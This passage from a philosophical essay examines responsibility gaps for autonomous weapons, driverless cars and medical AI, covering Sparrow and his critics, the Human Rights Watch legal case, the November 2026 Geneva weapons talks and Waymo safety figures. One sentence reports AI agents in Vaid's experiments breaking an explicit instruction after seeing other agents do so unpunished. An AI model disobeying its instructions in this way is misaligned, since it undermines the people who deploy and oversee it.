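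Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, adds that submarines have to stay silent to avoid detection, so they cannot keep in regular contact with an operator. He also rejects the idea that a weapon could act alone in easy cases and ask for help with hard ones, because recognising a hard moral case takes as much judgment as resolving it.

Even a person with the final say may depend on a machine. In the 2007 paper, Sparrow describes research on cockpit displays in which an AI interprets radar data and marks other aircraft with icons as friend or foe. A pilot who has only seconds to decide will rely on the icons. If an icon is wrong and he shoots down the aircraft, it is unclear whether he is responsible.

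The pressure that Sparrow predicted is real. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, describes growing fears that hesitation could become a strategic disadvantage. Official standards leave room for less human involvement. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's standard is "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's is "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect AI to often command future teams of people and machines.

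However, this pressure counts equally against a ban. A weapon that needs approval for each attack is not autonomous, so a rule requiring approval everywhere would be very close to the prohibition Sparrow wants. If states cannot keep to that rule because their rivals might break it, they could not keep to a ban either.

### Tolerable failures

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the comparison with child soldiers. They accept that children's actions can sometimes leave a responsibility gap. In their view, no one was fully responsible when two ten-year-olds murdered the toddler James Bulger in Britain in 1993, assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But they think that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Someone who entrusts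 a dangerous task to a person unfit to do it is negligent, like someone who lets a learner driver take the car out alone.

Sparrow could answer that Kony wanted atrocities, whereas a decent commander might have good reason to trust a well-tested machine. For such cases, Simpson and Müller use the idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system morally has to be. If a bridge collapses after rain expected only once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

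The same approach divides the blame for harm caused by an autonomous weapon. Regulators are to blame if they fail to set a proper standard, engineers if they fail to meet it, and officers if they use the weapon outside its permitted conditions. If everyone does their part and the weapon still kills a civilian, no one is to blame. Simpson and Müller accept that such blameless killings could happen, but deny that this makes the weapons impermissible. To be permissible, they argue, the weapons must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows.

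They do not defend this only by counting lives, because Sparrow's argument is about what armies owe each person. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and add a policy of their own, G.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
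| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die to make others safer, and those people could reasonably object. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could be like G. The attacker's soldiers would escape the danger, and civilians on the other side would face less danger than they do from human troops. They compare the weapons to a dam that might burst but still leaves the villagers below it safer than they were when exposed to natural floods.

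The dam comparison leaves out the fact that an invading army causes the danger from its own troops, whereas the council that builds the dam did not cause the floods. Sparrow similarly argues in his 2016 paper that when civilians say they would prefer robots to badly trained nineteen-year-olds, their consent means little because the same army creates both threats. He also denies that outperforming human soldiers is enough, since a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three.

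Simpson and Müller have a good reply if the war is just and the army would otherwise fight it with human soldiers, because using robots then makes civilians safer. The reply fails if a country goes to war only because robots have made war easier to wage, a danger Simpson and Müller acknowledge.

Whether any weapon would meet their conditions is an empirical question. They think a weapon is most likely to do so in the air, in space, under water and in nearly uninhabited country, where there are few civilians. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) likewise predicts that autonomous weapons may soon outperform human soldiers in air and sea combat. Sparrow concedes that machines could reliably tell military from civilian targets in such places, but doubts they could recognise an enemy too badly wounded or damaged to fight.

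### Whether the weapon decides anything

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard (2017) denies that machines can occupy any middle region. He argues in his post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre that a weapon either is a moral agent or is not. If it is, it bears responsibility itself, and it may also have rights, so reprogramming it or making it fight could be a serious wrong. If it is not, it is a set of human decision procedures in software form, morally no different from an office full of workers following the same procedures. Any harm it does is then either the fault of people who knew or should have known what they were contributing to, or a genuine accident.

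These are not the only possibilities, since a ten-year-old makes real decisions but isn't fully responsible for them. Robillard's account fits present weapons better than it fits the aircraft in Sparrow's example. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) offers a similar account, in which such weapons merely carry out their human programmers' targeting decisions.

By 2016, Sparrow had moved some way towards this position. He suspected that his argument about responsibility depended on a richer notion of autonomy, and he allowed that some planned weapons would have no agency and would simply transmit their commanders' intentions. He therefore based his case for a prohibition on respect alone, arguing that sending a robot to kill people treats them with contempt even if a human being is responsible for their deaths. He grants that what counts as contempt depends partly on convention. A reply,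 *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to robots as they got used to artillery.

Robillard also worries that talk of a responsibility gap gives designers and officers an excuse not to examine their own part in a death. Filler shares this concern and thinks the most pressing risk is that commanders will use these systems as a pretext to give up responsibility for their own judgment.

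### What the commander controls

Himmelreich grants that responsibility requires control, and that an officer may not control which particular targets a weapon attacks. His reply turns on a definition of control. An officer controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that, in all relevantly similar situations,

1. the outcome would occur if she gave the order, and
2. it would not occur if she did not.

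By this standard, an officer who sends out a weapon to look for targets does not control whether it bombs one particular column, because in a similar situation it might have bombed another. She does control whether it bombs any targets at all. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but he is obviously responsible. Good intentions do not remove responsibility either. If a mountain rescue commander sends rangers on a dangerous mission to save a climber, and both the climber and a ranger die, she may deserve no blame, but she has to answer for taking the risk.

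However, the broader outcome adds little. Once the weapon is on its way, it will bomb either some targets or none, so the officer controls this outcome only by controlling whether the weapon goes out. Sparrow never denied that she controls that. The officer is responsible because she sent the weapon out knowing what might happen. Himmelreich thinks she would usually know, because armies test new weapons and tell commanders how often they malfunction. She may also have further control. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can control a system without watching it work, by limiting how they use it and where they deploy it.

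This still leaves part of Sparrow's problem unsolved. Himmelreich holds the officer responsible for taking a risk, not for the bombing itself, and leaves open when she would be blameworthy as well as answerable. When a human soldier massacres prisoners against orders, he answers for the massacre and his commander answers for sending him. When Sparrow's aircraft does the same, the officer answers for launching it, but nobody answers for the massacre. If she knew that the aircraft often attacked surrendering soldiers, she was reckless and deserves severe blame. If careful tests had given no sign of this, she deserves little or none, and there is a responsibility gap.

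### Whether the condition proves too much

Ordinary weapons also cause deaths for which no one is to blame. A shell may have a hidden defect, or a careful pilot may act on false information. If every such death made the fighting unjust, no army could fight justly. A commentary in Asia Times adds that people rarely discuss an accountability gap for unguided missiles or landmines, although no human controls them during the deadliest part of their operation.

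Sparrow anticipated this objection. He treats accidents as regrettable but inevitable failures to meet the principles of just war, and objects only to weapons whose nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold individuals responsible for the casualties. He is also willing to condemn anti-personnel mines on this ground, since nobody who uses them takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

The distinction saves the condition, but it also makes it harder to apply to autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller imagine a weapon that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants. The officer sent it to kill combatants, so she seems as responsible for those 100 attacks as if her soldiers had made them. Only the exceptional attack, on the civilian, may leave nobody to blame.

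Sparrow would reply that the officer is not responsible for the other attacks either, because the weapon chose the targets. But officers are responsible for attacks they order human soldiers to make, and human soldiers are more autonomous than any weapon. Sparrow concedes in a note that other people can share responsibility for what an autonomous agent does, for instance by assisting it. His condition would therefore rule out a weapon only if wrongful killings were typical of it. Sending such a weapon into battle would be reckless, so the officer would be responsible after all, unless the weapon was so new that nobody yet knew how it behaved.

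### Which machines the argument covers

Some weapons have been able to fire on their own for decades. Hellström, in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, describes the Phalanx, a gun that has defended warships against missiles since the 1980s, and the SGR-1, a sentry robot for the Korean Demilitarized Zone with an automatic firing mode. He notes that even a landmine is fully autonomous in the sense that it acts independently, although it can do only one thing. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) gives a current example, the Bullfrog, which tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. The US Marine Corps selected it in July 2026.

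Sparrow's argument about responsibility covers none of these. He wrote in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were still like other long-range weapons that may go awry. The same is true of a gun that aims itself at drones. He was concerned with machines that form and revise their own goals. A ban on every weapon that can select and attack targets by itself would need another argument, and others exist. For example, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) suggests that collective responsibility could help with the gap, but would still prohibit weapons that operate with no human supervision.

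However, Sparrow's aircraft is less far-fetched than it was in 2007. The AI agents in Vaid's experiments broke an explicit instruction after seeing other agents do so without consequences. A weapon run by such an agent might disobey its orders even if its sensors were working. But an officer who deployed one today without testing for this would be to blame.

The argument does not extend easily to cars or medicine. An army sets out to kill people, and Sparrow asks what it owes to those it kills. Nobody sends out a driverless car to kill pedestrians, so a fatal crash does not show the same contempt for the victim's life. Patients can agree to let software read their biopsies, but civilians in a war zone have no real choice about which weapons an army uses near them. A dead pedestrian's family, like the relatives of someone killed in war, is still entitled to know why she died and who decided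 the car was fit for the road. The manufacturer can often tell them even if no one is to blame.

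## Who has called for a halt, and whether a gap justifies one

Sparrow's argument was about what armies owe the people they kill. The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons has added the legal worry that no court could convict anyone, or make anyone pay compensation, for what such a weapon did.

### The legal case against autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic made this case at length in *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report on future weapons that would choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. The report calls the problem a lack of accountability, though most of its argument concerns legal liability.

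A crime usually requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. A machine has no state of mind in the legal sense, so it cannot commit a war crime. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon into a village to kill the villagers is a war criminal, as she would be if she had used artillery. But if she sends it to attack soldiers and it kills villagers instead, neither she nor the machine has criminal intent.

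Prosecutors sometimes convict officers for crimes they did not order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is guilty if

1. she had effective control over a subordinate who committed a crime,
2. she knew or had reason to know about the crime, and
3. she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or punish it.

Human Rights Watch thinks none of the three conditions would be met with an autonomous weapon. The machine's act is not legally a crime, so the officer has no subordinate's crime to answer for. She may lack the technical knowledge to foresee the act. Even if she does foresee it, she may be unable to stop it because the weapon acts too fast or the radio link is down. She also cannot punish a machine afterwards.

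The first point is the strongest, because it follows from the wording of the doctrine and would hold however well the officer understood the weapon. The points about speed and broken links are weaker. An officer who launches a weapon knowing she cannot recall it has chosen to give up control, like the epileptic driver, and can be to blame for that choice. She may still escape conviction, because international criminal courts generally require intent or knowledge, and carelessness is seldom enough. The legal gap is therefore wider than the moral one, but it is easier to narrow, since states could make it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon recklessly.

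Civil suits face other obstacles. Human Rights Watch concentrates on the United States, where the law largely protects the armed forces from suits over combat. It also protects contractors who built a weapon to the government's specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew of. A victim who got past these protections would still have to prove, probably from another country and at great expense, that a very complex product was defective.

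Much of this also applies to ordinary weapons. A family whose house was hit by a missile from a crewed aircraft would face the same immunities, so autonomy explains little of the weakness of civil suits. The risk specific to autonomy is that it could remove the possibility of a criminal trial.

Human Rights Watch also finds no-fault compensation inadequate, because money does not punish anyone or express condemnation. This argument again depends on moral blame. If the officer, the engineers and the regulators all acted reasonably, convicting any of them would be unjust, even if the law allowed it.

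*Mind the Gap* presented the lack of accountability as a further argument for a ban, alongside existing ones such as the doubt that machines could obey the laws of war. Accountability has not become a larger part of the case since. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch extended its objections to cover policing and organised them around six rights and principles: life, peaceful assembly, dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and remedy. The report deals with accountability mainly under the right to a remedy. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), an appeal before the treaty talks of November 2026, led with the danger to civilians if states did nothing.

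Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that Human Rights Watch helped found, lists the lack of accountability as one of several problems with autonomous weapons, along with algorithmic bias, the reduction of people to data, and the risk that wars become easier to start. The coalition wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest.

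The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has taken a similar position since 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that are designed or used to attack people, and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all others, it would limit the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and require human supervision. It wants to protect civilians and ensure compliance with the law, and it objects on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to machines.

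The second ban bears on premise 2, although the ICRC does not present it as a remedy for responsibility gaps. An officer who cannot predict what a weapon will do may not meet the knowledge condition, so banning unpredictable weapons would remove those most likely to leave nobody to blame. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship could remain legal, since its crew know what it does and it does not target people. Neither organisation is asking states to give up every weapon that can select its own targets.

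### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

Before the convention's Seventh Review Conference, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a new protocol, with a draft in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru then offered a slower timetable, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

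The conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

Most of the bargaining was over wording. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that supporters of a treaty gave way during the last night. The proposed "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the text at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions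 was gone.

The conference therefore ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and Jurist reports that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a release in which the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, praised the achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

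Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots coalition published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count that campaigners could cite as a majority on their side. Jurist describes the same 98 states more cautiously, as "supporting or open to negotiating" an instrument. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) goes further than the coalition's count and reports that nearly 100 countries back talks on a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. But a binding instrument can regulate weapons without banning them, and the same article quotes the chair, Julien Thöni, as leaving open which weapons would fall under which kind of rule. The count is therefore good evidence of wide support for new law, but much weaker evidence of how many governments want a halt.

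Accountability was a secondary issue in these talks. ABC News described the seven countries' plan as a call for rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. According to Jurist, the main dispute was over whether the existing laws of war are adequate. Russia argued that they already cover autonomous weapons, while most governments replied that they were not written with automated targeting in mind.

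Both sides could be right. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians whatever the weapon, so in that sense they cover autonomous weapons. But a rule against killing civilians is hard to enforce when no defendant had the guilty mind that a conviction requires, and this was the point of *Mind the Gap*. Neither Russia's claim about existing law nor the American preference for voluntary guidelines solves this problem. Still, either government could accept that a weapon will sometimes leave nobody to blame and want it anyway.

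### Calls to halt other kinds of AI

Outside war, calls for a halt rest mostly on grounds other than responsibility gaps. In September 2021, Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously endanger human rights, to last until adequate safeguards existed. She also wanted a ban on uses that could not comply with human rights law. Her main concerns were privacy and discrimination, for example when police use face recognition in public places.

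In the accompanying report, her office did complain that secrecy and technical complexity stop people from understanding how AI affects them. This is close to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a public accountability gap. A government can close such a gap by publishing how a system works and letting citizens appeal against its decisions, so a temporary moratorium presumably seemed enough.

The title of *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), comes closer to a demand for a general halt. They rank AI agents by how much control the user gives up, and they argue that only those at the top, which can write and run new code without human limits on what they do, should never be built. The risks they describe grow with each step up the scale, and they worry most about safety.

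One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were coming. People checked other warning systems and found the error. They mattered because they could prevent a disaster, and if they had failed, having someone to blame would have been little comfort. This argument supports human control even if every responsibility gap could be filled, but it would lose its force if machines became better than people at catching such errors.

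The two best-known open letters are broader still. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. Its reasons included propaganda, job losses and the loss of control over civilisation. The letter also lists liability for harm caused by AI among the institutions that governments should build. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The statement mentions human extinction and the loss of freedom and dignity, but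 not gaps in blame.

Tigard describes pessimists who want a moratorium on AI systems, but the pessimists best known for writing about responsibility took narrower positions. Sparrow wanted to prohibit only a class of weapons, and Matthias did not ask for a prohibition at all. None of the prominent calls for a halt is a call to stop using AI in general because of responsibility gaps. The general argument for a halt combines Matthias's premises about control with Sparrow's conclusion about prohibition, but neither of them held both.

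The argument can be sound even if nobody has put it forward, but its lack of advocates suggests that the difficulty lies in premise 6, that doing without the machines would be less bad than the gap. Many writers accept that gaps exist and are bad, but far fewer accept this premise.

### The cost of going without driverless cars

Driverless cars allow an unusually direct test of premise 6. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million miles of driving up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

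Imagine a stretch of driving in which human drivers would have 100 injury crashes. On Waymo's figure, driverless cars would have 18. Suppose, very unfavourably to the cars, that every one of those 18 opens a responsibility gap and that none of the 100 would have. Count the harm of an ordinary injury crash as 1, and let *g* be the extra harm when there is nobody to blame. The cars are the worse option only if

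18 × (1 + *g*) > 100,

which means that *g* must be greater than about 4.6. The absence of a culprit would have to be more than four and a half times as bad as the crash itself.

The supposition is also far too harsh. Some of the 18 crashes will leave no gap, because another driver was at fault, no human could have avoided the accident, or somebody at the company was careless. If only one crash in ten leaves a gap, *g* has to exceed about 46. It is hard to believe that having nobody to resent harms someone 46 times as much as the crash that broke their leg.

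The calculation treats gaps as harms to be added up, so it suits the concerns that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci listed, such as weaker incentives and uncompensated victims. Those problems are real, but the crash figures already reflect part of the effect of weaker incentives. If a lack of blame had made Waymo so careless that its cars were more dangerous than human drivers, this would have been visible in the number of injuries.

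The figure covers only the roads and conditions in which Waymo operates, and another company's cars could do much worse. It also counts injuries, and deaths are harder to compare. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles on average, so they would be involved in only about three over 270 million miles. That is too few to show reliably how much less often Waymo's cars are involved in fatal crashes.

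Good averages can also hide particular faults. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept carrying passengers on city streets.

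This halt was based on safety rather than on the argument from responsibility, and no injury had occurred for which anyone could be to blame. California did not need to establish what a designer could have foreseen, or whether a car can be a moral agent. It found what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call a control gap and restricted where the cars could drive. Such a restriction can end when the company fixes the fault. A halt based on premises 1 to 5 would have to continue however safe the cars became, because the rare remaining crash might still leave nobody to blame.

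### What people are owed

A pessimist can reply that the calculation leaves out what is owed to the people who are killed. A hospital that halves its death rate still owes an explanation to the family of a patient who dies there, and pointing to the patients it saved does not provide one. On this view, nobody may impose a deadly risk on strangers unless somebody will be answerable if it goes wrong, even if doing so would save other people.

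This reply is better than the claim that gaps are extremely harmful, since it explains why adding up injuries might be the wrong method. Many people already reject that method in other cases. They think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with that patient's organs, even though more people would live. If the surgeon refused, he would only be letting the five die, which is usually less bad than killing.

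The same distinction is hard to apply to cars. Someone who has to cross a city endangers pedestrians whether she drives or takes a driverless taxi, and she endangers them more if she drives. Refusing the taxi does not leave strangers alone in the way that the surgeon's refusal to operate leaves his healthy patient alone. Likewise, a government that bans driverless cars still licenses human drivers, who will injure more people.

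A ban would not give victims the someone to blame that they lack either. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car has nobody to blame. Under a ban she would probably be unhurt, but more people would be injured overall. Many of them would have someone to blame, though they would probably not think that made up for their injuries. A pedestrian who did not know in advance whether she would be hit, or by which kind of car, would have every reason to choose the lower risk of injury that comes with allowing driverless cars.

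The remaining part of the reply is a claim to an explanation, an apology and compensation. A legislature can require the company to provide all three, whether or not anyone was at fault. The only thing the company cannot provide is a person who deserves blame, and that lack alone seems too little to justify keeping a more dangerous way of travelling.

Matthias's cancer program raises the same issue, but the numbers are less certain. In a clinic with no pathologist, patients would go without a diagnosis if the program were given up. In a clinic that has a pathologist, the program could be a second reader, and the harm of giving it up would depend on how many cancers it finds that the pathologist misses. Whether premise 6 holds therefore varies within medicine, and even between uses of the same program.

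For weapons the comparison is more favourable to a halt. No army has published anything like Waymo's record, and the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 shows why it would be unwise to assume that an army's record is good. Armies also have a substitute for autonomy. If the target is a group of people and there is time to look, a human operator can approve the attack, and the army keeps most of the weapon's range and accuracy. The army then loses little by giving up autonomy, so even a small responsibility gap would be enough to justify the change.

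The substitute fails when there are only seconds to decide. A crew that had to approve each shot against incoming missiles might die while deciding, and their gun threatens few bystanders at sea. Premise 6 is therefore plausible for many weapons that attack people but not for defences against missiles, and the ICRC would make roughly the same distinction.

This is harder to put into practice because, as Sparrow himself points out, an army that goes without autonomous weapons is at a disadvantage against an enemy that has kept them. Neither side has this disadvantage if both give the weapons up, which is a reason to want a binding treaty, but the Geneva conference has postponed a decision on one until at least 2028.

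## The claim that no gap exists

If autonomous systems never create responsibility gaps, nobody has to weigh the downsides of a halt. Some philosophers who deny that such gaps exist challenge premise 1, the claim that responsibility for a harm requires control and foresight. They think people can be responsible, at least in some sense, with less of either than Matthias demanded.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* describes two ways to deny a gap. One can say that the harm does not call for anyone to be responsible, or that ordinary ways of assigning responsibility already identify someone. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, reads Tigard as using both. On this reading, if people can trace a harm to a designer or a user, they can hold that person responsible, so there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target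 for blame either, the demand for a culprit was never legitimate, so there is still no gap.

This argument is inadequate because the lack of anyone to blame doesn't settle whether a harm needs a culprit. A village with no doctor still needs one, and the need for a culprit might or might not be similar. The argument also doesn't cover cases where a designer deserves a little blame but the harm seems to call for a lot. Tigard has a better argument, about what people can do when blame has no target.

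### Asking for reasons

That argument depends on separating the forms of responsibility. In *Big Data and the Threat to Moral Responsibility in Healthcare*, Tigard (2022) credits the philosopher Gary Watson with distinguishing attributability from accountability in 1996, and Shoemaker with adding answerability. Tigard thinks people debating gaps have focused too much on accountability.

In Matthias's example, a program wrongly diagnoses a healthy patient with cancer. If the clinic and the designers all took reasonable care, she has no good grounds to blame them. But she can still ask the clinic why it began treatment without a second test, and the designers why they accepted so many false alarms. The clinic can then add the test, and the designers can retrain the program.

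In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard writes that people can repair a mismatch in accountability "indirectly", through measures aimed at designers, programmers or users, or "directly", by pursuing forward-looking aims when they deal with the technology itself. His later paper *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* compares this with being upset at a careless friend. People tell the friend they are upset partly to get an apology and a change in behaviour, and demanding reasons can achieve much of that without blame.

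*Mele's Digital Zygote*, a 2025 reply to Tigard, accepts that debugging is a proper response to a faulty neural network but objects that it does nothing to stop developers from releasing unsafe products. A regulator could answer this objection by requiring developers to give reasons before a release as well as after an accident.

A more basic objection is Da Silva's point that closing one gap can leave another open. The patient may understand exactly why the program made its mistake and still have nobody to resent for it. Tigard's remedies are worth having, but they don't give her what Matthias said was missing.

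They also work less well for opaque systems. Tigard's early reply was that normal adults often fail to give adequate reasons for their decisions too. That is true, but a doctor who disagrees with a colleague can at least ask about the colleague's evidence and reasoning. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, whom Tigard cites in the 2022 paper, argue that a doctor cannot do this with an algorithm. In that paper, Tigard concedes that demanding answers becomes harder as doctors rely more on systems nobody can explain, and that this may open a gap in some forms of responsibility.

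The concession is awkward because asking for reasons was supposed to help when blame failed. It also brings Tigard close to Matthias's original dilemma. Tigard writes that hospitals can hold back from using the new systems and lose some of their benefits, or use them and loosen their commitment to finding someone responsible. He leans towards using them.

### Property or practice

Tigard could say that this treats responsibility too rigidly. His argument involves a dispute about what makes anyone responsible. On one view, responsibility is a property that a person has because of facts about her, such as what she knew and what she controlled, and other people blame her correctly when they get those facts right. On the other view, responsibility consists in a practice, and a person is responsible because it is fitting for others to hold her responsible.

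The second view goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". According to *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2024), philosophers before Strawson mostly assumed that being responsible comes first, and much of their work was about whether people have the free will it requires. Strawson turned attention to what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment at being treated badly. Watson read him as making the radical claim that these attitudes are "constitutive" of responsibility, so that regarding someone as responsible just is being prone to react to her in these ways. Scholars disagree about whether Strawson meant this.

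On both views, a drunk driver who hits a cyclist is responsible. On the property view, she is responsible because she knew the danger and chose to drive. On the practice view, she is responsible because it is fitting for the cyclist to resent her, and her knowledge and choice help explain why it is fitting.

The two views can give different answers in new cases. If responsibility is a property that requires control, then nobody is responsible for what a machine does when nobody controlled it, regardless of how people feel about it. If responsibility is a practice, people can adapt it. Hospitals already answer for what their staff do, and patients might come to hold them responsible for their software in much the same way. On the practice view, the hospitals would be responsible once that response was settled and fitting.

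Tigard is closer to this second view. He calls responsibility "a dynamic enterprise", and in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021) he locates it primarily in the communities whose members hold one another to account. But he treats the two views as ends of a scale and doubts that many philosophers hold either in pure form. He also accepts that AI systems are too unlike people to bear the same sorts of responsibility, although in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* he considers ways of holding machines responsible.

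The obvious objection is that a practice can be mistaken. Toddlers would not become responsible for breaking things if most people began to blame them. Defenders of the practice view answer that a response such as blame also has to be fitting. Oimann and Tollon give the example of someone who sees a long brown piece of wood in the water and takes it for a snake. Her fear is rational given what she believes, but it does not fit the facts.

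Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are willing to blame robots. Oimann and Tollon think these findings are a problem for everyone in the debate, but most of all for Tigard, because if people's reactions make someone responsible, he has to take seriously the possibility that robots are to blame. He can reply that blaming a robot is misplaced, like fearing the piece of wood, but then he needs to explain why blame fits a person and not a robot. If the answer is that the person understood what she was doing and could have done otherwise, he is again requiring control and foresight, which brings back premise 1.

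Vallor and Vierkant agree with Tigard that responsibility is a flexible set of social practices, but they object that he does not explain what justifies those practices. They borrow an explanation from the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who think that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. On this view, patients could justifiably hold a software company responsible even if it had only weak control over its product, because the pressure would lead the company to take more care.

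This is promising for companies that have something to learn. It helps less with a company that already took every reasonable precaution, as the one in Matthias's argument did. Blaming that company could hardly make it more careful and might only make it less willing to admit errors.

### The lorry driver

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects premise 1 without relying on the practice view. He argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, because many people are answerable for any harm it causes. On his account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if

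1. she caused it or contributed to causing it, and
2. she had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

Neither condition mentions fault. Kiener doesn't claim that they cover every case of answerability, only that anyone who meets both is answerable.

Kiener takes his main example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child. He was not negligent, and he neither intended nor could have foreseen what happened. Williams used the story to describe agent-regret, the particular sorrow of someone who wishes his own actions had not played a part in a tragedy. Kiener uses it to argue that the driver is answerable for the death, because he caused it and because everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians.

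This means that the child's parents are entitled to ask him what happened, and he owes them a reply. The reply may be short: he can say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control, and assure them that he took care. He owes them this even if they already know all the facts from a police report, because part of what he owes them is to tell them himself.

Shoemaker would disagree, because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment. The driver doesn't endorse any reason for hitting pedestrians, and since he did nothing wrong, he has no grounds for changing how he drives. So Tigard and Kiener both recommend answerability but mean slightly different things by it, and Kiener needs an argument for his version.

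Kiener takes this idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. If a father had good reason to take his children to the beach today and didn't, he now has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow, making it up to them in some other way, or at least apologising. He has this reason even if he had a valid excuse for not going. Kiener argues that the driver's obligation to guard against accidents persists in the same way after the accident, and that answering to the parents is a central part of the next best thing.

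The comparison is imperfect because the father did not do what he had reason to do, whereas the driver took all the care his obligation required. Kiener admits that he is stretching the idea. The driver failed only in the sense that his precautions were meant to prevent a death and a death occurred anyway. Somebody who thinks the driver's obligation was only to take care can say that he fulfilled it completely.

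Kiener's other argument is more convincing. A driver who walked away, saying the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, would be treating the parents with contempt. A passer-by who walked away might be unkind, but the parents would not have the same claim on her. This difference needs an explanation, and Kiener proposes his account as the best one, though he does not claim the argument is conclusive.

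Under strict answerability, a driver must account for his conduct however careful he was, but he can do so by showing that he took care, and this can clear him of blame. Strict liability differs because proof of care would not change whether he is liable.

### The driverless lorry

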